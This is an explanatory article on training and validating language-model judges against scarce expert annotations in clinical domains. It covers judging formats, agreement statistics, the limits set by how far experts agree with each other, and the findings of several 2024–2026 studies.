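# Training judge models from scarce expert annotations in specialist domains

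## What is a judge model, and why are expert labels the bottleneck?

A judge model is a language model that grades the output of other models. It receives a text, such as a hospital discharge summary drafted by another model, along with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score, a preference or a flag. Researchers mostly call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. They adopted it because models now produce open-ended text far faster than people can read it, and because such text has no answer key. Many different summaries of the same hospital stay can be correct, and errors in a summary can look fine to a reader.

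Almost anyone can check a judge's verdicts on everyday tasks, but hardly anyone can check them on a drug dose, a limitation period or a statistical method, and those who can are practitioners with other work to do. An expert label is one such practitioner's judgment of one output, or of one criterion of it. Developers collect expert-labelled outputs into a gold set, which they use to tune or test the judge. The labels are slow to gather and expensive. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) put the cost of human evaluation of one answer to a Rwandan health worker at $9.17, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive judge model they tried.

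### What goes in and what comes out

Judges work in pointwise, pairwise and pass-or-fail formats. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models in all three formats on documents from a German university hospital.

In pointwise judging, the model receives one text and one criterion and returns a label, usually a point on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5. For example, the judge might give a summary of a radiology report a 4 for succinctness. To apply a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that often carry weights, the judge rates the text on each criterion separately. If the judge rates too high or too low, a hospital that relies on these ratings may choose an unfit model.

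In pairwise judging, the judge receives two texts that answer the same task, along with a comparative question, and returns the better one or, if the instructions allow it, a tie. A law firm might submit two memos on the same lease dispute and ask which applies the statute more accurately. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 49 health studies, recommends this format for subjective qualities such as clarity of explanation, because both people and models answer more consistently when they compare than when they score. But the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of outputs (ten outputs make 45 pairs), and a preference doesn't show whether either text is fit to use.

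In the pass-or-fail format, the judge receives a text and the definition of a fault, and returns whether the fault is present. For example, it might check for errors in a section of a letter that explains a tumour board's recommendation to a patient. This format is the closest to a safety check. The judge's mistakes can let harmful text through or produce so many false alarms that clinicians stop trusting the flags.

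Good results in one format are weak evidence of good results in another. In the German audit, judges that came near the human level in one format fell short of it in others. The audit did not test the same texts in two formats, so differences between the documents may explain some of the gap, but a team that switches format would still be unwise to rely on its old validation.

### Why cheaper yardsticks fall short

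Before judge models, developers scored generated text by its overlap with a human-written reference text. BLEU counts how many of the short word sequences in the generated text also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. Both take very little compute, but both fail to recognize paraphrases. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) gives an example from radiology. One report may mention a "blunted costophrenic angle", a sign of fluid at the base of the lung, while another mentions "trace pleural effusion", the fluid itself. The phrases are clinically equivalent but share no words. Across the seven models compared in the paper, BLEU for a full report never rose much above 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

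High overlap scores can also be misleading. A report that drops the "no" from "no pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) keeps almost all of its overlap with the reference but reverses the finding. *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out that radiology reports often score well on BLEU and ROUGE-L without being clinically reliable. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two systems that write clinical notes. Their ROUGE scores were almost equal, but five human reviewers, three of them medical experts, read 40 notes and found that one system contradicted itself far more often about the patient's age, gender or the body part concerned.

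BERTScore, a later metric, compares words by their meaning, as represented by a language model, instead of looking for exact matches. *RadEval* (2025) reports that it handles rewording better than the overlap metrics do, but that all of these metrics are poor at measuring clinical correctness.

These metrics do have some value. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), a study of reports on cone-beam CT scans, BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated with clinicians' preferences at 0.53 to 0.56 in absolute value, and with their ratings of medical safety at 0.45 to 0.48. Correlations of this size are enough for a rough first sort of many reports, but far too weak to decide whether a particular report is safe, and the study still uses expert scoring for that.

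If overlap metrics are inadequate, one alternative is to hire lay people, who cost far less than physicians. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health and took two model answers to each. They asked ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists, ten lay people for each field and a GPT-4 judge which answer was better. The judge agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and the psychologists 60%, while the experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time, respectively. The judge agreed with the lay people about 80% of the time.

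A team that validated this judge against lay raters would therefore have reported a better figure and drawn the wrong conclusion. The experts' written reasons show what the lay comparison missed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what disorder they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked such problems and tended to treat more detail as more clarity, while the experts wanted something a client could absorb. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the judge leans towards lay preferences because lay people supply much of the feedback used to train these models, but they did not test this directly. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and 25 questions per field is a small sample, so the figures are best read as a warning about lay validation, not as an estimate of how current judges perform.

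### Three jobs for the same labels

Expert labels are needed to define the standard, tune the judge and test it. A label used for either of the first two purposes is largely unusable for testing, which is why a gold set that looks large enough often turns out to be too small.

To define the standard, experts write criteria for what counts as good, label a first batch, find that they disagree, and revise. Someone also has to decide whose label stands when disagreement remains. For the patient letters in the German audit, two oncologists marked errors independently, and a section counted as faulty if either had flagged a major or critical error. How disagreements are resolved can matter more than which judge is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites a judge that reached 0.83 agreement when it had to match at least one expert, but 0.51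 when it had to match the majority.

Tuning is anything developers do to bring the judge closer to that standard. They may put labelled examples into the prompt, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change. A developer who tries four prompts and keeps the one that best matches the experts has also tuned on the labels, even though no training took place.

Testing needs a held-out test set, meaning labels that were not used for any of this. A judge chosen because it fitted a particular set of labels will usually fit new ones less well. Keeping labels separate is hard in practice. Pakull and colleagues end their audit with a case study of what would change if a judge replaced the expert panel, but they chose the judge for each format by how closely it matched the same panel's ratings. The error rates they report are therefore, if anything, slightly too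 low.

In the 49-study review, Li and colleagues consider a test of a judge strongest when experts produce the reference answers or annotations in advance, since this provides an independent standard for the judge. They consider it weaker to have experts rate the same outputs as the judge or review a sample of its verdicts afterwards. Experts who review verdicts may also simply agree with what they have read.

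Expert labels also cover fewer cases than their number suggests. In the pairwise part of the German audit, four clinicians compared 35 pairs of discharge summaries on five criteria, which produced 700 separate judgments of only 35 pairs. More raters and criteria make the verdict on each text more reliable and detailed, but only new cases can show how the judge handles texts it has not seen.

### How to measure the match

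Suppose that an expert and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 outputs. The numbers are invented.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict, which here is 68 plus 17 out of 100, or 85%. This is respectable by current standards. In the 134-study review, Li and colleagues found a median of 83% among the 13 studies that compared judges with experts in this way. But raw agreement overstates the judge's skill, because a judge that passed every output unread would still agree with this expert 71% of the time.

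Chance-corrected measures allow for that. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall shares of passes and fails but assigned them at random. The judge passes 80% of outputs and the expert 71%, so by chance they would both pass 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.568 of outputs and both fail 0.20 × 0.29 = 0.058. That makes p_e 0.626, and kappa is 0.224 / 0.374, or about 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything scores exactly 0. The same review cites a study in which the two measures also differ, with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

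Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can give a three-point disagreement more weight than a one-point disagreement.

Gwet's AC differs from kappa in how it estimates chance agreement. Kappa can be very low when one category is rare, even if the raters almost always agree. Pakull and colleagues chose Gwet's coefficients for this reason, since some of their criteria concerned stigmatising language, which seldom occurred. AC1 is for yes-or-no labels, and AC2 is for ordered scales.

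These coefficients can give different values for the same judge on the same outputs, so they are not interchangeable. Many papers label the values using the Landis and Koch scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". On the 100 invented outputs, the judge's kappa is 0.60 (moderate) and its AC1 is 0.76 (substantial).

None of the measures so far separates the two kinds of mistake, and in specialist work the difference is usually the whole point. Treat a fail as the thing to detect. Precision is the share of the judge's fails that the expert also fails, 17 of 20. Recall is the share of the expert's fails that the judge catches, 17 of 29. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. (Some studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for fails and the F1 for passes. Here it is 0.80, because the judge does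 well on passes.)

| Measure | Calculation for the invented example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (68 + 17) / 100 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.85 − 0.626) / (1 − 0.626) | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 0.150 / 0.372 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (0.85 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.370) | 0.76 |
| Precision on fails | 17 / 20 | 0.85 |
| Recall on fails | 17 / 29 | 0.59 |
| F1 on fails | 2 × 17 / (20 + 29) | 0.69 |

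A judge with 85% agreement thus lets through 12 of the 29 outputs that the expert would have stopped. If the outputs are letters to cancer patients, those misses matter more than the agreement rate. Pakull and colleagues put recall ahead of precision in the pass-or-fail format because a missed error can hurt someone, while a false alarm takes up some of a clinician's time. In their audit, choosing a judge by chance-corrected agreement would have ruled out the one that caught the most errors. That judge had the highest recall, 0.90, but the lowest agreement, 0.52, because it flagged a great deal that the oncologists had not.

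But the recall figure rests on only 29 outputs. A standard 95% confidence interval around 17 out of 29 runs from about 41% to 74%, so the true recall could be below half or fairly good. Using half the gold set for tuning would widen the interval to about 36% to 80%. Tuning and testing compete for the same labels, and this affects recall on serious faults first because they are usually the rarest labels in the set.

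Scores on a scale need other measures of agreement. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts, rather than from differences between raters or noise. Spearman correlation compares only the order, so it is 1 whenever the judge and the expert rank the texts identically. A judge that scores every summary exactly one point higher than the expert does has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the expert, yet it never assigns the right score. This constant offset lowers some versions of the ICC but not others, so a paper needs to state which version it used. The offset doesn't matter if the aim is to find the better of two systems, but it matters a lot if a hospital releases every summary the judge scores 4 or above, because that includes summaries the expert would score only 3.

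### The state of practice in 2026

Two scoping reviews, which map a literature without pooling its results, appeared in spring 2026, and both show very fast growth in studies of judge models in healthcare. Of the 134 studies in one review, 7 are from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Of the 49 in the other, one is from 2023, 12 are from 2024 and 36 are from the start of 2025 to January 2026. The totals differ because the reviewers searched different databases and applied different criteria, so the trend is more informative than either count.

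Pointwise scoring was the primary method in 42 of the 49 studies (85.7%), and pairwise comparison in the other 7 (14.3%). Li and colleagues criticize researchers in their sample for using pointwise scoring regardless of the task, and think this partly explains why agreement with experts varies so much on complex reasoning. That is plausible, but a review of this kind cannot show it, because agreement would vary on hard tasks with any scoring format.

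Most of the 49 studies involved few experts. The median number of human validators was 2 across all the studies and 3 among the 36 that had any. The other thirteen (26.5%) did not check the judge against a person at all. Only five studies had 20 or more validators, including HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, which had 262 physicians. On a panel of two or three, one unusually strict or lenient member can shift the standard, and the shift is unlikely to be noticed. The validators ranged from graduate students to board-certified specialists with decades of practice, and the reviewers found no stated credentials for six of the studies.

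## How far do experts agree with one another?

Qualified people often disagree about open-ended medical writing, so two or three validators may not be enough. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) asked four medical experts to compare 246 pairs of summaries of health questions, answers and doctor-patient dialogues, and to choose the better summary in each pair or call a tie. All four gave the same answer on 19.2% of pairs, and at least three did on 54%. The average kappa between experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets, so on some datasets they agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance. Many pairs were close in quality, which made agreement harder.

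Ratings on a scale show a similar spread. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-item tool for rating accuracy, safety, empathy and other qualities on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Fifteen clinicians tried it on 250 outputs, with three or four rating each output. Depending on the task, two clinicians gave the same rating 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. When the researchers merged the scale into "agree" and "disagree", this rose to 59.3% to 79.6%, so much of the variation was about how good an answer was rather than whether it was acceptable. But on the task with the least agreement, two clinicians still gave different answers about two-fifths of the time, counting cases where only one marked an item "not applicable". All 15 clinicians were also investigators on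 the study, so outsiders might agree less.

Agreement can vary widely even within one specialty. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria. *VERA-MH* (2026), which concerns safety in mental health conversations, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between practising clinicians.

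The ICC can be low even when experts agree. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 15 reviewers rated ten explanations, and about 90% of ratings fell within one point of the explanation's median. Gwet's AC2 was 0.62 to 0.71, but the ICCs were low because the reviewers liked all ten explanations, which differed little in quality. Any panel will look unreliable by ICC if the gold set contains no bad outputs.

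### The ceiling on a judge's score

Think of an expert's score as the sum of two parts. One is the consensus, meaning the average score that a very large panel of similar experts would give. The other is this expert's own deviation from it on this item. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the consensus. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the expert's deviations, then:

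correlation(judge, expert) = correlation(judge, consensus) × √r

The correlation with the consensus cannot exceed 1, so the correlation with one expert cannot exceed √r. For a reliability of 0.43, the ceiling is about 0.66. A developer who doesn't know this might go on tuning a judge that already matches the consensus perfectly. (A judge can break the ceiling by learning one expert's habits from that expert's labels, or by luck in a small sample.)

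Averaging several experts raises the ceiling, because their deviations partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k experts:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.43 and three experts, the formula gives 1.29 / 1.86, or about 0.69, which raises the ceiling to 0.83. The psychiatrists' ratings follow the formula closely. Across all criteria combined, Jafari and colleagues found a reliability of 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three.

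The figure of 0.43 comes from *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for medical language models, in which clinicians scored 56 outputs. It is an ICC for the average of two clinicians' scores. Li and colleagues, in their 49-study review, quote it simply as agreement between clinicians, and it is easy to mistake for the reliability of one clinician. Applying the formula in reverse gives about 0.27 for one clinician, which lowers the ceiling to 0.52. Three clinicians would then reach a reliability of 0.53 instead of 0.69. These numbers are rough, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.43 runs from about 0.30 to 0.59.

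### Why a judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other

If two experts each have reliability r, their ratings correlate at r, because both experts deviate from the consensus. A judge will agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other if its correlation with the consensus is above √r, which is a single expert's correlation with the consensus. For example, if r is 0.43, a judge that correlates with the consensus at 0.70 will correlate with each expert at 0.46, even though it accounts for only about half of the variation in the consensus.

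In *MedHELM*, Bedi and colleagues found that a jury of three models agreed with clinicians slightly more (ICC 0.47) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.43). Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, think this probably reflects the jury's consistency, not better judgment. Even BERTScore reached 0.44 in the same comparison, which supports their explanation. The jury was also compared with the clinicians' average score, which is less noisy than one clinician's and so easier to match. With a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.69, the jury's lead could easily be due to chance.

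*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) has a more convincing example. A jury of ten models checked whether given facts appeared in clinical summaries, and reached a kappa of 0.81 with the majority vote of seven physicians. A single physician reached 0.67, though the confidence intervals overlap. The majority of seven physicians is unlikely to be wrong about whether a fact is in a summary, so agreement with it is some evidence of accuracy. It would be weaker evidence on a question of treatment, where most physicians can share a mistake.

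Chen and colleagues compared each of their four experts with the majority of the other three, then compared GPT-4 with the same majorities. On average, the experts matched the majority 45.1% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 46.95% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives the experts 47.38%, which would put them ahead of GPT-4.) GPT-4 was therefore about as close to the panel as a typical member, but its mistakes were different. Like the judge that Szymanski and colleagues tested, it agreed more with lay people (64%, on the three datasets that lay people also judged) than with the experts (51%), often because of fluency or surface detail.

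GPT-4 matched at least one of the four experts on 83% of pairs, but this is a very weak test. Whenever the experts disagreed, their answers covered at least two of the three possible answers. Random guessing would have matched at least one expert on 60% of pairs or more.

### Why experts disagree

An expert who disagrees with the consensus may be the only one who noticed a dangerous drug interaction, but the ceiling formula treats all such disagreement as noise. How a team should handle a disagreement depends on its cause.

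When a criterion is unclear, each expert applies their own standard. Under one criterion, psychiatrists rated whether a response set proper boundaries and was clear about the limits of a language model. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5, because hardly any reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2.

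Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that better measurement would not resolve. The interviews support them on the conflict, but the criterion was also broad enough to include both standards. If they had asked separately whether the response states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, both psychiatrists would probably have given the same answers. The disagreement would then have been about how much each answer should count, which one person can decide once instead of leaving it to recur in hundreds of labels. *VERA-MH* gives some support for this approach, partly crediting narrower questions, asked in a set flow, for agreement of at least 0.77 between clinicians and judge models. However, narrow questions may miss what the experts were worried about.

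Results from HealthBench give less reason to expect that rewriting criteria will improve agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgments in which physicians decided whether a response met a single criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36 given the overall pass rate of 77%. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise the ceiling on agreement. However, their analysis can only detect whether some criteria cause more disagreement than others, so it would miss any vagueness that all 34 criteria share.

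Missing information about the case had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had tagged the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty may have made little difference because physicians who agree that the evidence is unsettled can also agree on whether a response admits it. The remedy for missing context is to add the facts, such as the patient's age or current drugs, or to let experts mark a case as impossible to judge.

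This finding is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' view that legitimate expert disagreement sets the ceiling on complex reasoning tasks. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably carelessness or inconsistency. A team can measure this by showing the same expert the same item twice, some time apart. No physician in the HealthBench data graded a case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not estimate it. They cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies and, on slides with atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer), agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Removing outlying raters does little to help. In HealthBench, ignoring the votes of seven outlying physicians cut disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Collecting more labels per item works better, since random errors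 tend to cancel out.

More labels will not settle a real difference of professional opinion. In interviews for a study by Jafari and colleagues, one of three psychiatrists put avoiding harm first, another wanted responses that would keep the person engaged and looking for help, and the third cared most about cultural context. Their ratings differed more on responses about suicidal thoughts than on responses about ADHD. A larger panel would only give a more precise estimate of how common each outlook is. Whoever is responsible for the product has to choose a standard or have the judge model report a separate result for each outlook. Such disagreement may be less common than the study suggests, because Jafari and colleagues chose the psychiatrists for their different backgrounds and orientations.

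### Adjudicate, vote or keep every label

In adjudication, the experts discuss the items they disagree on, or a senior colleague decides. This suits disputes that evidence can settle. If one of three pharmacists spots a drug interaction, the other two will probably change their minds when they see it, whereas a vote without discussion would go against the one who spotted it. But adjudication takes more expert time, and people may defer to whoever is most senior. Cornelisse and colleagues admit that some of the apparent agreement on their own panel's rubric may have been silence or deference.

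A majority vote keeps the opinions independent and needs no further meetings. It also handles random mistakes well. If each of three experts is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But voting works badly with an even number of experts, because they can split equally. In 12 of the pairs that Chen and colleagues examined, two experts preferred one summary and two preferred the other, so the vote produced a tie, which none of the four had chosen. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases have exactly two graders, so most disputes there have no majority.

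Keeping the whole distribution means recording every label, such as two passes and a fail, instead of reducing them to one. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this because a single "correct" label makes it impossible to distinguish a judge that is wrong from one that sides with a minority of physicians. Jafari and colleagues also want to preserve disagreement, since averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3 that neither psychiatrist believes is right. However, three labels give only a rough estimate of the distribution, and a hospital must still either send a letter or hold it back.

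Storing every expert's label is sensible, whichever rule the team uses to combine the labels, because the team cannot recover individual labels from a majority.

### One label each, or three?

A team with a budget for 300 expert labels could have 300 outputs labeled once each or 100 outputs labeled three times each. The better choice depends on what the team wants to know.

For a fixed number of labels, labelling more outputs once each gives a more precise estimate of a system's average quality than labelling fewer outputs repeatedly. With 300 labels and a reliability of 0.43, the standard error of the average is 0.058 standard deviations for 300 outputs labelled once and 0.079 for 100 labelled three times. Labelling a new output reduces the noise from both the choice of outputs and the experts, while a repeat label reduces only the noise from the experts. The team should still spread the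 outputs among several experts, or one strict expert will shift the average.

The two designs give almost equally precise estimates of how well a judge tracks the consensus. If the true correlation is 0.80, the standard error is about 0.064 with single labels and 0.067 with triple labels, after dividing by √r to undo the effect of the ceiling. But that correction requires a value for r, which can't be estimated from a set with only one label per output, so at least some outputs need a label from a second expert.

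Repeat labels are most valuable for rare, serious faults. Suppose that 10% of outputs contain such a fault, and that each expert judges 90% of faulty outputs and 90% of sound outputs correctly. The table shows the expected results for three designs under these invented numbers.

| Design | Labels used | Real faults labelled as faults | Sound outputs labelled as faults | Apparent recall of a perfect judge |
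|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 outputs, one label each | 300 | 27 of 30 | 27 | 50% |
| 100 outputs, majority of three | 300 | 9.7 of 10 | 2.5 | 79% |
| 200 outputs, one label each, then two more for each flagged output | 272 | 17.8 of 20 | 3.4 | 84% |

With single labels, half of the "faults" in the gold set are not real faults, so a perfect judge would appear to miss half of them. Labelling every item three times fixes most of these errors but leaves only about ten real faults to test on. In the third design, adapted from *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), experts label every item once and then use the remaining labels on the items whose label is least certain. This does better than either of the other designs and takes fewer labels, but nobody rechecks the two real faults that the first expert missed.

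The calculation also assumes that experts make their mistakes independently. If they apply different standards, as the psychiatrists did, the extra labels will mostly reflect which experts happened to review the output.

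## How closely do judges match clinicians, and where do they part?

Judges match clinicians best on narrow, structured tasks and worst on open-ended reasoning. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and reported agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation tasks, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning.

These ranges are only a rough guide because they mix different measures, and some of the gap between two ranges may come from the choice of statistic. The lowest figure for complex reasoning, 0.47, is the jury's ICC from *MedHELM*, while the highest matches a macro-F1 from HealthBench. The ranges also depend on how tasks are grouped, and elsewhere the review gives a range of 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning.

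A judge's agreement with experts is more informative when compared with the experts' agreement among themselves, on the same items and by the same measure. On HealthBench, macro-F1 was 0.57 to 0.71 between model and physician, and 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. The low figures reflect the difficulty of the task at least as much as any weakness in the judge.

### Tasks on which judges come close

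One of the most favourable results comes from the Mayo Clinic. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 1,285 real exchanges between 112 surgical patients and an AI assistant that answers questions about their procedures. Two physicians independently decided whether each question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The two decisions give four categories, and the judge chose the same category as the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. It caught 322 of the 357 responses the physicians considered wrong. The 35 it missed made up about 4% of the responses it passed.

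The task suited a judge because the prompt took the model through the same decisions that the physicians made, in order, and supplied the patient's procedure, the passages that the assistant had retrieved and other approved clinical guidance. The team refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions and then left it unchanged for the real ones. In the most common disagreement, which occurred in 50 exchanges, the judge failed an answer that the physicians had accepted. In half of these, the judge required something more specific, such as the exact timing the patient had asked about. The confidence interval for kappa (0.823 to 0.882) is probably too narrow, because many exchanges came from the same patients and the analysis treated them as independent.

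Judges also do well when answers are very short. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQADE, 3,800 German exam-style questions with one missing term each. Five models filled the gaps, and physicians who could see a reference answer marked each response correct or incorrect, or declined to judge it. On the core of 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, the best of nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the panel's consensus. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the consensus of the other nine physicians. The weakest judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, reached only 0.327, even though this is about as easy as judging medical text gets.

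In ophthalmology, how closely the judges matched the clinicians depended on the criterion. For *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) collected eye-related questions from YouTube comments and had four models answer them. Two judge models compared each answer with a reference answer, and a third broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident then rated 640 of the answers by the same criteria. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters.

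| Criterion | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

On accuracy and empathy, the judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other. The ophthalmologist had written the reference answers, so the judge was partly applying that person's own standard. That can't fully explain the result, because the resident also agreed with the judge more than with the ophthalmologist. The empathy result may be largely due to a simple definition. An answer earned the top score if it explicitly acknowledged or supported the patient's feelings, which a model can recognize from a sentence or two without knowing whether the comfort was apt. The researchers chose the 640 answers so that the judge had rated about half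 of them inaccurate. Kappa could be quite different in the full set, where most models were right more than 95% of the time.

### Judging what is missing

The ophthalmology judge did worse than a second doctor on only one criterion, completeness. The definition was lenient, since an answer was complete if it addressed every medical question the patient had asked.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition, under which an answer is incomplete if an omission could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay care. They tried three judge models with rubrics ranging from a simple three-point scale to a checklist for each question. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66.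 Using the judges would have saved clinicians almost no work, because to catch 90% of the incomplete answers they would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

Better prompts mostly made the judges flag more answers. When the researchers added worked examples and an instruction to search for omissions, the F1 of one judge, Llama 3.3-70B, rose from 0.42 to 0.75 on HealthBench, while its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. The judge had become stricter but no better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones, so a team that tracked only F1 would have wrongly concluded that it had improved.

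Even when a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. For one answer about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning against using weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing warnings about contraindications such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who used the judge's reasons to improve the model would not have addressed the clinician's concern. When the verdicts differed, at least half of the judges' false alarms were about nonessential gaps, and roughly half to three-quarters of their misses were omissions they had not detected at all.

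The HealthBench part of this study has a weak reference standard because its "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1, which checked answers against criteria that clinicians had written. But clinicians labelled the other dataset, MedExpert, directly, and the judges did even worse there, with no AUC above 0.56. The strongest judge was GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, so stronger models might do better.

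### What changes when a judge replaces the panel

In their German audit, Pakull and colleagues tested which decisions would change if a hospital used a judge instead of its experts, which agreement statistics do not show. Because European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside servers, they used six open-weight models, with 24 to 235 billion parameters, that a hospital can run on its own computers. They tried each model with the raters' rubric alone, with added rules from the raters' training manual, and with example judgments. They also took a majority vote of three models. The table gives Gwet's coefficients for the judges' agreement with the experts, averaged over criteria, and for the experts' agreement among themselves.

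| Texts | Format | Expert-labelled material | Judges and experts | Among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Pointwise | 2,695 ratings | 0.62–0.87 | 0.96 |
| Summaries of nursing records | Pointwise | 3,990 ratings | 0.69–0.86 | 0.80 (scales), 0.96 (yes or no) |
| Pairs of discharge summaries | Pairwise | 700 ratings | 0.20–0.50 | 0.78 |
| Letters to cancer patients | Pass-or-fail | 710 sections | 0.52–0.88 | 0.89 |

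Pakull and colleagues then replaced the panel with one well-matched judge in each format. This changed 57.2% of the rating categories in the pointwise format (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 64.8%) and 41.7% of the winners in the pairwise format (26.9% to 58.4%). The pass-or-fail judge, the most sensitive of all the judges tested, missed 10.2% of the major and critical errors (5% to 18%). The least sensitive judge missed 87%.

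A judge can score above 0.8 in the table and still change more than half of the ratings, because the two measures treat small differences differently. On a five-point scale, the coefficient for scales counts a one-point difference as 94% agreement, whereas the substitution test counts any change of category. Individual clinicians also differed from the consensus. The audit's human benchmark for average error was 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries. Without a figure for how often a single clinician would change the category, it is hard to tell how much of the 57.2% is ordinary disagreement.

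The direction of the judge's disagreements with clinicians is more worrying than their number, because most fell on the same side, whereas random disagreements would partly cancel out. On the report summaries, the judge rated succinctness higher than the clinicians did more often than lower, by a margin of 96.2% of items, and the margin for accuracy was 63.8%. On the nursing summaries, it underrated thoroughness by 69.1%. A hospital that relied on this judge would probably have asked for longer summaries and worried less about errors than its own clinicians did.

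No prompting configuration improved all three formats for any model. The rules from the training manual increased every model's error in the pointwise format, although they were written to help people apply the criteria. Examples reduced it for most models. The majority vote brought no clear benefit.

Pakull and colleagues also report that pointwise judges diverged most from the experts on items where the experts were unanimous, which should be the easy ones. This result depends heavily on their measure, which compares the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the experts' scores. If all the experts give a 4, any other score is a large divergence. If they give a 2, a 3 and a 4, the judge will probably match one of them. By average error, the judges did slightly better on items with more agreement, and their pairwise accuracy was also higher on those items. The unanimous cases still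 deserve separate attention, because expert disagreement can't explain a judge's mistakes there.

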